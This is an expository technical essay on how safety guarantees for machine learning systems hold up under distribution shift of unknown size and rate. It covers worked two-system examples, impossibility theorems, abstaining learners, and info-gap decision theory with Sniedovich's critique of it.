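# Designing AI safety guarantees when the rate of environmental change is unknown

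## What does a safety guarantee assume about change?

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim, based on a proof or test results, that the system will fail no more often than a set limit. Engineers have long made such claims for bridges, aircraft and pressure vessels, and developers now want them for driving software, medical classifiers and autonomous AI agents. But a machine learning system is trained on examples and tested on similar ones, and in deployment it may meet situations unlike those examples. Researchers describe the situations a system meets with a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each one. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution in training or testing and the one in deployment.

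In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that harm in deployment probably comes from some difference between deployment and training, because developers are unlikely to have released a system that did harm in training. Plaut allows for exceptions, such as faults too rare for testing to catch. In one of Plaut's examples, neural networks learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and then did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Plaut also thinks such shifts are inevitable for any system used in the world, because no training set covers every situation and the world keeps changing after training ends. A safety guarantee therefore has to allow for some amount of change, which is difficult when nobody knows how fast the change will come.

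### The form of the claim

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, write the claim in a form that fits most guarantees of this kind. Let P be the distribution in testing, Q some other distribution, and ρ a distance. Then:

for every Q within distance ρ of P, the expected loss under Q is at most C.

A loss is a number that scores how bad an outcome is. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the expected loss is the failure rate, or risk. The bound C grows with ρ and approaches the expected loss under P as ρ goes to zero. Weber and colleagues compute C from test samples alone, without looking inside the model.

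The certificate gives no limit for a Q farther away than ρ. The only assumption about change is the choice of the set, which the proof takes as given. If the set is widened indefinitely, hardly any useful claim remains.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems that come with quantitative safety proofs, defines a guarantee relative to a "world model", a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings behave. Even if the proof is correct, the system may still cause harm if the world does something the model left out. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines safety as reducing both risk, which is the expected cost when the probability distribution is known, and epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the distribution is not fully known. Measuring a failure rate in testing helps estimate the risk but does not reduce the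 epistemic uncertainty.

### An example with two systems

Suppose that tasks are either routine or novel, and that 5% of the tasks in testing are novel. A developer has to choose between two systems. System A fails on 0.1% of routine tasks and 4% of novel ones. System B fails on 0.3% of routine tasks and 2% of novel ones. The requirement is an overall failure rate of at most 1%. (The numbers are for illustration only.)

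If p is the share of novel tasks, the two risks are:

- A: 0.001(1 − p) + 0.04p = 0.001 + 0.039p
- B: 0.003(1 − p) + 0.02p = 0.003 + 0.017p

When the novel share is 0.05, as in testing, A fails on 0.295% of tasks and B on 0.385%. Both pass, and A looks better. A's risk reaches the 1% limit when 0.001 + 0.039p = 0.01, or p ≈ 0.23, so the novel share can rise by about 0.18 before A breaks the requirement. Engineers would call this a safety margin, which Varshney and Alemzadeh define as the difference between the largest load a structure can bear without failing and the load it was designed for.

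### Measuring the size of a shift

Saying that a shift has size 0.18 requires a distance between distributions, and the choice of distance matters more than it may seem.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. If every task is either routine or novel, and the probability of a novel task is 0.05 in one distribution and 0.23 in the other, the distance is 0.18.

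Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. *First-order Methods for Variational Inequality Problems with Semi-Infinite Constraints* (2026) describes it as the minimum total cost over all permissible transport plans. It requires a measure of how far apart two situations are, which total variation ignores. Suppose developers test a delivery robot only at 20 °C. If every deployment run takes place at 21 °C, all the probability moves by one degree, so the Wasserstein distance is 1 degree. The total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because the two distributions have no temperature in common. If instead one run in fifty takes place at 70 °C and the rest at 20 °C, the Wasserstein distance is again 1 degree (0.02 × 50), but the total variation distance is only 0.02. Which of these shifts counts as "large" depends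 on whether slight warming in every run or extreme heat in a few runs affects the robot more.

Even when the distance is fixed, the set may allow more or fewer kinds of change. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) contains a theorem that allows any change within the distance. If a result holds with probability at least 1 − α under the original distribution, it holds with probability at least 1 − α − ρ under any distribution within total variation ρ. By the same arithmetic, system A's failure rate could rise from 0.295% to 0.295% plus ρ, so it is guaranteed to stay within the 1% limit only up to ρ ≈ 0.007. The earlier calculation gave 0.18, about 26 times as much.

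Both figures are correct, but for different sets of shifts. The figure of 0.18 applies when only the mix of routine and novel tasks changes and each kind stays as difficult as it was. The general theorem also covers a Q that moves probability onto exactly the tasks that A gets wrong. Saying only that a system "tolerates a shift of 0.18" is therefore not very informative, because it leaves out which shifts are covered.

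### Changes in the inputs and changes in the right answer

In the example, only the inputs change, as the share of novel inputs rises. The right output for a given input may also change. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) give the example of tax law, where the same taxpayer attributes may no longer indicate compliance after a reform.

The distinction matters in practice because one kind of change is easier to notice than the other. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) explains that a monitor can detect a change in inputs without knowing the correct answers, but detecting a change in the relation between input and answer typically requires labelled data, meaning cases with the correct answer attached. For system A, an operator who can recognise a novel task can count them. But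 suppose a new regulation makes A wrong on 8% of novel tasks, up from 4%. The share of novel tasks stays at 5%, and A's risk, now 0.001 + 0.079p, is still under half a percent, so nothing looks wrong. However, the tolerated shift has dropped from 0.18 to about 0.06.

Some guarantees rule out changes in the correct output for a given input. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives its risk bound by assuming that only the inputs change, and by no more than a Wasserstein radius ρ, which the designer either prescribes or bounds from data. This assumption can be reasonable, but even when it holds, the training data may not determine the correct output for a new input. Plaut gives the example of a coffee-making robot that was trained with a clear work surface and then deployed where there is a vase on it. Breaking the vase might be good, bad or neutral, and all three are compatible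 with the training data.

### Size, rate and the expiry date

The discussion so far has covered the size of the shift but not its speed. Webb and colleagues define terms for both. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between the distributions at its start and end. Its path length is the total distance covered between those points, including any detours. The drift rate is the distance covered per unit of time, and the average rate over a period is the path length divided by the length of the period.

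Write Δ for the drift rate. If the novel share climbs steadily, the life of a guarantee is:

life = tolerated shift ÷ Δ

If novelty rises by one percentage point a week (Δ = 0.01), system A stays within its limit for 0.18 ÷ 0.01 = 18 weeks. At ten points a week (Δ = 0.1), it exceeds the limit in less than two weeks.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in testing | 0.295% | 0.385% |
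| Novel share at which risk reaches 1% | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Tolerated shift | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Life at 0.01 a week | 18 weeks | 36 weeks |
| Life at 0.1 a week | 1.8 weeks | 3.6 weeks |

A developer can work out the tolerated shift before release from the system, the requirement and the test conditions, but the rate of change, Δ, depends on the world. If the developer knows only that Δ lies between 0.01 and 0.1, A's guarantee could run out anywhere between the second week and the eighteenth, a range too wide to be much use for planning.

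Path length is never less than magnitude, so when drift wanders, the formula gives only a minimum life. If the novel share rises from 0.05 to 0.15 over ten weeks, falls back over the next ten and repeats the cycle forever, Δ stays at 0.01 and the formula gives 18 weeks, but A never breaks its limit.

The expiry calculation needs a ceiling on the drift in every period, because a long-run average can hide a sudden jump. Cerqueira and colleagues call a drift abrupt when the distribution changes from one state to another at once, gradual when the old and new states coexist for a time and more and more cases come from the new one, and incremental when a single state evolves continuously. Suppose A's operator opens the service to a new group of customers and the novel share goes from 0.05 to 0.30 overnight, then stays there. Averaged over a year, that drift is less than 0.005 a week, so the formula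 would give about 38 weeks, even though the guarantee ended on the first night.

Another option is to forecast the drift. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, tried this for a model that closely resembles the example, with "calm" and "crisis" periods in place of routine and novel tasks. The change in risk equals the change in the crisis share multiplied by the difference between the crisis risk and the calm risk. For system A, this is (p − 0.05) × 0.039. Poudel built a penalty from this idea and tested it on 25 years of stock index data. When calculated with the crisis share that later occurred, the penalty tracked the actual gap between training and deployment performance fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.729). When estimated from the training data alone, it showed no significant correlation. Past crises were not a reliable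 guide to when the next one would come, which suggests that one can know all about both regimes and still know almost nothing about Δ. Stock markets are perhaps an unusually hard case, and crises are rare, so the result does not rule out forecasting elsewhere.

### Guarantees that someone keeps up

A developer can establish a guarantee once, at design time, or keep renewing it during operation. Product certification mostly works the first way. *SoK* (2026) studies failures in Common Criteria evaluation, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. It describes a certificate as covering one version of a product in one configuration. It says both start to change as soon as the product ships, but nobody is responsible for monitoring the changes, and they trigger no warning or revocation.

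For autonomous vehicles and similar products, opinion has moved towards renewing safety guarantees over time. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the safety standard UL 4600 requires developers to collect measurements during operation that would reveal violations of their safety claims, and to act on what they find.

Renewal shortens the period over which an assumption about change has to hold, but it does not remove the assumption. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) are unusually explicit about this in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*. Their controller keeps a robot away from obstacles using an imperfect model of its motion, plus a margin to absorb the model's errors. The controller starts with a large margin known to be safe and runs statistical tests as the robot moves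 to certify smaller ones. A certificate shows that the probability of an error larger than the margin was below a level α at some moment in the past. In one simulation with artificial stock prices, a margin was certified on day 725, and the probability of an error larger than that margin later rose above α again.

To act on a certificate now, the controller needs a bound on how much the risk may have risen since the certificate was issued. It uses the smaller margin only while that bound stays within a buffer, the gap between α and the risk limit α₀. In a simulated maze with α = 0.25 and α₀ = 0.30, the buffer was 0.05. With the crudest bound on change, the robot kept on average 97% of its original margin, so the certificates barely reduced it. With the most refined bound, it kept 52%. The controllers differed only in how tightly they could bound the change, so the extra caution in this test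 came from knowing less about it.

A schedule of checks also needs some ceiling on Δ, which nobody can yet supply with confidence for advanced AI. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026), on AI agents that certify the meaning of the terms they share, warns that stale certificates give false confidence. It recommends periodic re-auditing, at a frequency that depends on how fast the agents and their context change. If a weekly count for system A finds the novel share at 0.15, a margin of 0.08 is left. That margin lasts eight weeks if the share grows by 0.01 a week, which is ample time for another count, but at 0.1 a week it runs out before the next one.

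Designers who don't know the rate of change can use several kinds of methods. Info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate, sets no bound on its error, and ranks designs by the largest error each can tolerate while still meeting its requirement. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the method of that name, which selects the decision that performs best under the worst probability distribution in a set whose size the designer chooses beforehand. Parameter-free adaptive methods keep adjusting the system's decisions during deployment, and their performance bounds hold even when the rate of change is unknown.

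## Can any guarantee survive change of unlimited size?

If a system has to answer every case, test data alone cannot certify its failure rate under an arbitrary new distribution. For example, suppose system A fails on 0.295% of tasks in testing. Its developer would collect the same data in two different worlds, because the test tasks come from the same distribution P in both. In the first world, the deployment tasks also come from P, but in the second, every deployment task is one that A gets wrong.

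A certificate is a number C that the developer computes from the test data as an upper bound on the share of tasks A fails. The data are the same in both worlds, so C is too. C has to be 100% to be valid in the second world, and the developer doesn't know which world they are in, so 100% is the only value that is always valid. More testing doesn't help, because the second world is compatible with any amount of data from P.

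The second world is plausible because an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it, as Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations*. Their example is spammers who distort explicit images until detectors miss them. Even without an adversary, a system trained on lung scans made before 2019 may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19, because those scans contained none.

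### Seeing the new inputs is not enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner with more to go on. It receives examples with correct answers from the training distribution, plus examples without answers from deployment, and then picks a rule for answering. They considered three assumptions:

- The inputs in training and deployment are similar. (Their distance compares probabilities only on regions where two candidate rules disagree, so it can be small when the total variation distance is large.)
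- At least one candidate rule has a low error rate in both.
- The right answer for a given input stays the same.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared good rule are together sufficient. Ben-David and colleagues proved that unchanged answers cannot replace either of them. If answers are unchanged but only one of the other two assumptions holds, to within any tolerance ε > 0, there are input distributions on which every learner can fail, however many examples it has. For some assignment of right answers in deployment, there is a probability of at least 1/2 that the learner's rule has an error rate of at least 1/2, which is no better than tossing a coin.

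The conditions on the candidate rules are mild. When similar inputs are the missing assumption, the theorem needs at least three rules whose sets of positive answers are nested on some part of the input space, as they are for thresholds. When a shared good rule is missing, an infinite input space and a finite VC dimension are enough. (The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible way.)

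The proof again uses two worlds. The inputs are closely spaced points on a line, numbered in order. Training uses only the odd points, where the right answer is always 0. Deployment uses only the even points, where the right answer is always 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Any interval contains nearly equal shares of odd and even points, so the training and deployment inputs look similar. No point occurs in both training and deployment, so no answer has changed. The learner sees the same data in both worlds, and any answer it gives on an even point is wrong in exactly one of them. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

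This is less artificial than it looks. Ben-David and colleagues note that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to turn up twice, so almost any pattern of answers is consistent with the assumption that an input's answer stays the same.

The theorems do not cover a developer who can collect some correct answers in deployment. They are also worst-case results, since the bad assignment of answers may depend on the learner. Ben-David and colleagues grant that adapting to new domains works in practice, but they rule out a proof, based on those assumptions alone, that it will work.

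A common remedy is to reweight the training examples so that their inputs resemble those in deployment. Ben-David and colleagues constructed two cases with the same training data, in which inputs lie between 0 and 1 and deployment uses only a small stretch at the top. Reweighting cuts the deployment error from 100% to zero in the case where the training answers for that stretch still hold, but raises it from zero to 100% in the case where they are reversed. Two years later, Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though most of those examples can be unlabelled.

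Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, cite another source for the claim that learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible: Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*. Sutter and colleagues do call the problem "hopeless", but in a remark in their introduction, without a proof. Their theorems are positive and rest on two main assumptions:

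- Certain averages in deployment lie within known limits. For example, the average patient is between 40 and 45 years old.
- Among all distributions that meet those limits, the deployment distribution is the one closest to the training distribution in relative entropy, a measure of difference based on ratios of probabilities.

The method uses N training examples to produce a decision and a ceiling on the decision's expected loss in deployment. The probability that the true expected loss exceeds this ceiling shrinks roughly as e^(−rN), where r is a radius that the designer sets.

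Sutter and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives no probability to events impossible in training is the closest one for some choice of averages. This doesn't show that the assumption about closeness is mild in practice, because their proof builds those averages from the ratio of deployment to training probabilities, and a developer would have to know the shift already to calculate that ratio.

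### Rare disasters

The simplest way to get a guarantee back is to limit the size of the shift. Suppose the total variation distance between P and the deployment distribution Q is at most δ. It follows directly from the definition of that distance that for every event E:

Q(E) ≤ P(E) + δ

No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. Moving probability δ from cases outside E to cases inside E produces a new distribution at distance δ from the old one, and E now has probability P(E) + δ.

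| Probability in testing | Upper limit when δ = 0.001 | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.011 | 1.1 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0011 | 11 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001001 | 1,001 times |

A shift of δ = 0.001 hardly matters for a failure rate of 1%, but it allows a disaster with a tested probability of one in a million to become about a thousand times more likely. To guarantee that this probability at most doubles, δ would have to be no more than one in a million.

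A shift of 0.001 is also easy to miss. If a new kind of situation makes up one deployment case in a thousand, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that it does not appear in the first thousand cases.

The full thousandfold rise happens only if all the shifted probability goes to disasters. That is unlikely to happen by accident, but an adversary who repeats a known error would try to cause it.

### What each assumption buys

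A limit on the density ratio bounds the probability of rare events much more tightly than a limit on total variation distance. If no situation is more than w times as likely in deployment as in testing, then Q(E) ≤ w × P(E) for every event E. Suppose the share of novel tasks rises from 0.05 to 0.23 and nothing else changes. Each novel task is then 4.6 times as likely as before and each routine one is less likely, so w is 4.6 and the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster rises to at most 4.6 in a million. A bound based on the total variation distance, which is 0.18 here, would allow a probability of 18%. But no finite w works if deployment includes a situation that never occurs in testing. Sutter and colleagues add that the ratio is generally difficult to estimate because the deployment distribution is unknown.

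As the odd and even points show, assuming that the right answer for each input stays the same gives no guarantee by itself, but it does simplify other bounds. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a bound on deployment error that adds four terms: the lowest error any candidate rule achieves in training, a statistical term that shrinks as the training sample grows, the average change in the right answers, and the total variation distance. If the right answers stay the same, the third term is zero, but the fourth remains.

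Wasserstein distance can be used if the loss is smooth, meaning that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two situations. If probability has to move an average distance of ρ to turn P into Q, the expected loss rises by at most L × ρ. For the delivery robot tested at 20 °C, suppose the loss is the delay and each degree adds at most two minutes. A Wasserstein shift of one degree then adds at most two minutes to the average delay, whether every run is one degree warmer or one run in fifty takes place at 70 °C.

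Li and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for ordinary training and give an example in which the loss does grow in proportion to the shift. The bound is of little use for crashes. A robot that works at 49 °C may fail completely at 50 °C, so the loss jumps from 0 to 1 over a tiny distance and L is huge. The odd and even points have the same problem, because each point has to move only one place but the right answer may flip.

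Knowing the direction of a shift sometimes makes its size irrelevant. If the share of novel tasks can only fall, system A's failure rate never exceeds the 0.295% found in testing. But if the share can only rise, A gets worse, and we can't tell from the direction alone by how much. Li and colleagues study a stock-planning problem of this kind, in which planners know that demand will rise but may be wrong about the amount.

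| Assumption | What it buys | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance at most δ | The probability of any event rises by at most δ | Disasters much rarer than δ |
| Density ratio at most w | The probability of any event grows at most w times | Situations absent from testing |
| Unchanged answers for each input | Nothing alone, but one term less in other bounds | Any change in the inputs |
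| Smooth loss, and Wasserstein distance at most ρ | Expected loss rises by at most L × ρ | Failures that set in suddenly |
| Known limits on averages, and the closest distribution that meets them | A ceiling on expected loss | Shifts that are not the closest |
| Known direction | Whether the failure rate can rise at all | How far it rises |

### Declining to answer

A system that may abstain can avoid the problem of the two worlds by answering only where all possible worlds agree. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, turn this into a procedure. They assume that one fixed rule gives the right answer for every input, in training and in deployment, and that this rule belongs to a known class. The learner then works as follows:

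1. It keeps every rule in the class that gets all the training examples right.
2. If all the remaining rules give the same answer to a new input, it gives that answer.
3. If they disagree, it abstains.

The true rule is always among the remaining rules, so any answer they all share is correct. The proof doesn't depend on where the input came from, so it holds under any deployment distribution, even one that has no inputs in common with training. No learner can certify more answers than this, because wherever two remaining rules disagree, either could be the true one. Balcan and colleagues call a learner "robustly reliable" if its answers also come with a radius within which an attacker can alter the input without making the answer wrong.

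Suppose the delivery robot has to judge whether a road is icy, and the true rule is that roads are icy below some temperature. The warmest icy road in training was at −3 °C and the coldest ice-free one at 2 °C, so every threshold between those temperatures fits the data. The robot can certify that a road at 45 °C is free of ice, even though the training data included no road that hot, but it has to abstain at 0 °C. It could therefore have to abstain on every road after a small shift that brought them all close to freezing, yet on none after a huge shift towards hot weather.

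Balcan and colleagues prove that the expected share of undecided cases is at most Θε + γ, where ε shrinks as the number of training examples grows and γ is a small allowance for an unlucky training sample. The disagreement coefficient Θ measures how much of the deployment distribution lies where nearly correct rules disagree. For each r above ε, the rules whose error rate in training is at most r may disagree on some inputs. Θ is the largest value, over all such r, of the probability of those inputs in deployment divided by r.

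For example, suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true threshold is 0.5. If deployment inputs have the same distribution, Θ is 2. If they are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55 instead, Θ is 20. With ε = 0.01, and ignoring γ, the share left undecided is at most 2% in the first case and 20% in the second.

The main weakness is that the designer has to know the class. If the robot's class also contained rules under which very hot roads counted as icy, the robot couldn't certify the road at 45 °C. If the class contained every possible rule, the robot would have to abstain on every input it had not already seen. If the class leaves out the true rule, certified answers can be wrong. They can also be wrong, with no warning, if the right answers change after training. Most of the demand for such certificates would be for neural networks, but Balcan and colleagues list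 an efficient version for them as an open problem.

*Proofs as Explanations* (2025), a later paper on the same idea, examines how few training examples are enough to certify a single answer, including for inputs outside the range of the training data. The ice-free road at 2 °C would be enough on its own to certify the answer for the road at 45 °C.

Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee allows a small error rate and requires a sample of unlabelled inputs from deployment. Their algorithm first trains a rule h. It then looks for another rule that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many deployment inputs, abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such rule. The guarantee covers any training distribution P and deployment distribution Q, as long as the right answers follow one fixed rule from a class of finite VC dimension d. With n examples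 from each distribution, the abstention rate under P plus the error rate under Q is at most about √(d/n), with high probability. No algorithm can do much better. Without a shift, an algorithm can achieve about d/n. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the shift therefore raises the figure from roughly 0.01% to 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The guarantee limits abstention under P but sets no fixed limit under Q. The abstention rate under Q can exceed the rate under P by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, so a system facing entirely unfamiliar inputs may abstain on all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues also advise against using the method where uneven abstention would itself do harm, as with face classifiers trained mostly on light-skinned faces.

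### Newer results on abstention

In these methods, the learner starts with clean training data. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a harder problem, in which cases arrive one at a time. Some come from a fixed "ordinary" distribution, and an adversary can insert any others it likes. After each case, the learner is told the right answer, which always follows the same rule, but never whether the case was ordinary. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the case was ordinary.

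A learner that knows the ordinary distribution can keep its total number of errors and needless abstentions over T cases to the order of log T. Edelman and Goel prove that without this knowledge the total is at least of order √T, even for a very simple class of rules. For a million cases, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000, ignoring constants. In their proof, the adversary divides the cases into about √T blocks, each with its own distribution, and picks one block's distribution at random to be the ordinary one. The learner can't tell which one was picked, so it risks a needless abstention whenever it declines to answer and an error whenever it answers.

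*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the tradeoff between wrong answers and needless abstentions over T cases. If the adversary must fix its insertions in advance and the class of rules has finite VC dimension d, then for any 0 ≤ α < 1 a learner can keep its wrong answers to order T^α and its expected needless abstentions to order d × T^(1−α). No learner can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor. With a million cases and d = 1, for example, a learner could have about 1,000 wrong answers and 1,000 needless abstentions, or about 100 wrong answers and 10,000 needless abstentions. The guarantees are weaker and cover fewer classes when the adversary can react to the learner's answers.

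For a robot or an AI agent, abstaining usually means stopping partway through a task. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers a system that imitates an expert and then moves to an environment that responds differently to its actions. The system has recordings of the expert's actions in the old environment, but from the new one it has only the sequences of situations the expert passed through. It follows one policy (a rule for choosing actions) and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit the recordings would choose a different action. For policies that involve no randomness, the number of recordings needed does not grow with the length of the task, as long as the total penalty for a run stays bounded. With a simpler method that checks each step separately, the number grows with the square of the length.

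In this model, the system incurs no loss for anything that happens after it stops. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over in a blizzard, which is reasonable if there is somewhere to pull over. But stopping in the middle of a motorway or a surgical operation may be more dangerous than continuing.

Tests on language models suggest that abstention can leave many inputs unanswered. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports results for two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, in nine shifted environments. The target was an error rate of at most 5% among answered cases. When the researchers certified confidence thresholds using only data similar to the training data, most runs produced no acceptable threshold, and the models answered 0% and 1.4% of the shifted inputs. With a 10% target, two of the abstention rules answered between 33% and 60%, but they missed the target in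 3 to 6 of 27 tests (11% to 22%), depending on the model and the rule. The certificates allowed for a 10% chance of failure. The shift may have weakened them, though 27 tests are too few to be sure.

### What is provable with no bound on the shift

A test result remains true as a statement about the test. Some statements about deployment also hold under every distribution of inputs:

- A property proved for every possible input holds however often each input occurs. If a proof shows that a robot's controller never commands a speed above 2 metres per second, no change in the inputs can break that limit.
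- If the failure rate for each kind of task stays fixed, the worst of those rates is a ceiling for any mix. System A fails on at most 4% of tasks and system B on at most 2%. By this measure B is the better choice, although A did better in testing.
- If the right answers follow a fixed rule in a known class, every answer that a reliable learner certifies is correct.
- If the class also has a finite VC dimension, the learner finds out the right answer after each case and an adversary fixes its insertions in advance, the learner can keep its wrong answers to order T^α over T cases, however many cases the adversary inserts.

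Each statement still assumes that something stays fixed, whether the controller, the difficulty of each kind of task or the rule behind the right answers. If the system may abstain, no theorem can limit how often it abstains under an arbitrary shift. For example, if the candidate rules disagree on every deployment case, a reliable learner avoids errors by abstaining each time, and a person or another system has to handle all the cases.

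## How does info-gap analysis work without a bound, and is its robustness only local?

A developer who cannot justify any limit on the shift can still use info-gap decision theory to compare designs by how much shift each one tolerates. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineering professor at the Technion in Israel, developed the theory for decisions in which the best available models and data may be badly wrong and nobody knows by how much. Its main critic, the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich of the University of Melbourne, argues that such an analysis covers only conditions close to a guess.

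### From a best estimate to a robustness value

Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, builds an analysis from a model of the system, a performance requirement and a model of the uncertainty. For systems A and B, whose failure rates depend on the share p of novel tasks, the steps are:

1. The analyst takes a best estimate of the uncertain quantity. Here it is the share of novel tasks in testing, 0.05.
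2. Around the estimate, the analyst draws nested sets. U(h) contains every share p between 0 and 1 for which |p − 0.05| ≤ h. When h is 0 the set contains only the estimate, and each larger h gives a set that includes all the smaller ones. The number h is the horizon of uncertainty, and nobody knows its true value.
3. The developer sets a requirement: the failure rate must not exceed R. Here R is 1%.
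4. The robustness ĥ is the largest h for which the failure rate stays within R at every p in U(h).

No step needs a probability for p or a limit on h. Both systems do worse as the novel share rises, so the worst case in U(h) is p = 0.05 + h. Setting the failure rate at that point equal to R and solving for h gives:

- A: ĥ = (R − 0.00295) / 0.039
- B: ĥ = (R − 0.00385) / 0.017

For R = 0.01, ĥ is 0.18 for A and 0.36 for B, which favours B. These are the tolerated shifts from the original example, so the calculation there was already an info-gap analysis.

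The numbers subtracted from R are the failure rates in testing. If a developer promises exactly the failure rate measured in testing, ĥ is zero, and any rise in the novel share breaks the promise. Ben-Haim calls this property "zeroing". A looser promise always has at least as much robustness as a stricter one. According to the formulas, permitting another 0.1 percentage point of failures increases the shift system B can tolerate by about 0.06, and the shift system A can tolerate by less than half as much.

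The uncertain quantity can also be a whole history. Harp and Vesselinov (2018), in *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory*, studied how much of a chemical spill to remove from the soil above an aquifer. Their best estimate was a curve of the contaminant's flow into the water over time. Their sets contained all curves whose total squared deviation from that estimate, relative to the size of the estimate, was at most h². One extreme pulse could count the same as a long run of small deviations, so the sets did not limit how fast the flow could change. A developer could treat the path of the novel share over a year the same way.

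### Why the preferred system depends on the requirement

A fails less often than B when the novel share is below 0.091, and more often when it is above. At the crossing, both fail on about 0.45% of tasks. The robustness values cross at the same failure rate:

| Highest permitted failure rate | ĥ for A | ĥ for B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.027 | 0.009 | A |
| 0.4545% | 0.041 | 0.041 | Equal |
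| 1% | 0.18 | 0.36 | B |
| 2% | 0.44 | No share breaks the limit | B |

Ben-Haim (2024), in *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load*, calls this a preference reversal. A designer who looks only at test results picks A, but Ben-Haim considers A's lead in testing a poor reason to choose it, because that lead has no robustness. The lecture's example is a beam, fixed at one end, that the designer can stiffen or damp to resist vibration. Stiffening gives more robustness while the expected load lasts, and damping gives more afterwards, so the choice depends on when the requirement has to hold.

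An early application to machine learning showed a similar reversal. Engineers were using neural networks to detect structural damage from acoustic and ultrasonic signals, and Worden, Pierce and Manson (2006), in *Robust Reliability of Neural Networks Using Information-Gap Models*, named signal variability and noise as potential problems. These could make field data differ from the training data. Pierce and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of neural network robust reliability using information-gap theory*, trained simple networks by conventional methods and calculated how their outputs responded as uncertainty in the inputs grew. The network that did best when uncertainty was low was not, in general, the best when it was high. The test cases were an artificial two-dimensional problem, vibrations from an aircraft wing sorted into nine classes, and breast cancer records. The uncertainty sets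 covered the inputs but not changes in the right answers.

Change can also be favourable. Opportuneness, written β̂, is the smallest horizon at which some case in the set would reach a goal much better than the requirement, so lower values are better. Suppose the goal is a failure rate of 0.2%. System A reaches it if the novel share falls to 0.026, so its β̂ is 0.024. System B fails on 0.3% of routine tasks, so it can never reach the goal and its β̂ is infinite. A is therefore more opportune, although B is more robust. Robustness matters far more for a safety claim, because a possible windfall doesn't compensate for a possible breach of the requirement.

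### Sniedovich's argument

Sniedovich began a public campaign against info-gap at the end of 2006 and has called it a "voodoo decision theory". The tone is harsh, but the mathematics deserves attention. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, argues roughly as follows:

1. ĥ depends only on what happens between the estimate and the nearest point at which the design breaks its requirement.
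2. Under severe uncertainty, the estimate is poor and probably substantially wrong.
3. The true value may therefore lie far outside the region that determines ĥ.
4. So a large ĥ is no reason to believe that a design can withstand severe uncertainty.

The first premise is a matter of definition. Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* shows that ĥ is the same as a much older measure called the radius of stability. This is the radius of the largest ball around a nominal value within which a system remains stable, and it is usually used to study small disturbances. Sniedovich also proves that ĥ stays the same however much the full range of possibilities grows, provided that the range already extends a little beyond U(ĥ). For system A, ĥ is 0.18 whether the maximum possible novel share is 0.3 or 1.

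Ben-Haim (2010) more or less supplies the second premise. In a set of answers to common questions, he recommends info-gap precisely for situations where the best models and data are highly uncertain.

Sniedovich illustrates the problem with an investor who divides a budget between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the best estimates of the two returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% into the first asset, and ĥ is 7.2. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust choice is an even split, and ĥ is 14.1. An investor with no confidence in either pair of estimates has no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

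A separate objection is that info-gap is not new. Ben-Haim had described it as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich proved that it is an instance of Abraham Wald's 1945 maximin rule, which selects the decision with the best worst outcome. In the proof, the developer chooses both a system and a horizon h, and an opponent then chooses any p in U(h). The developer scores h if the system meets its requirement at that p, and 0 otherwise.

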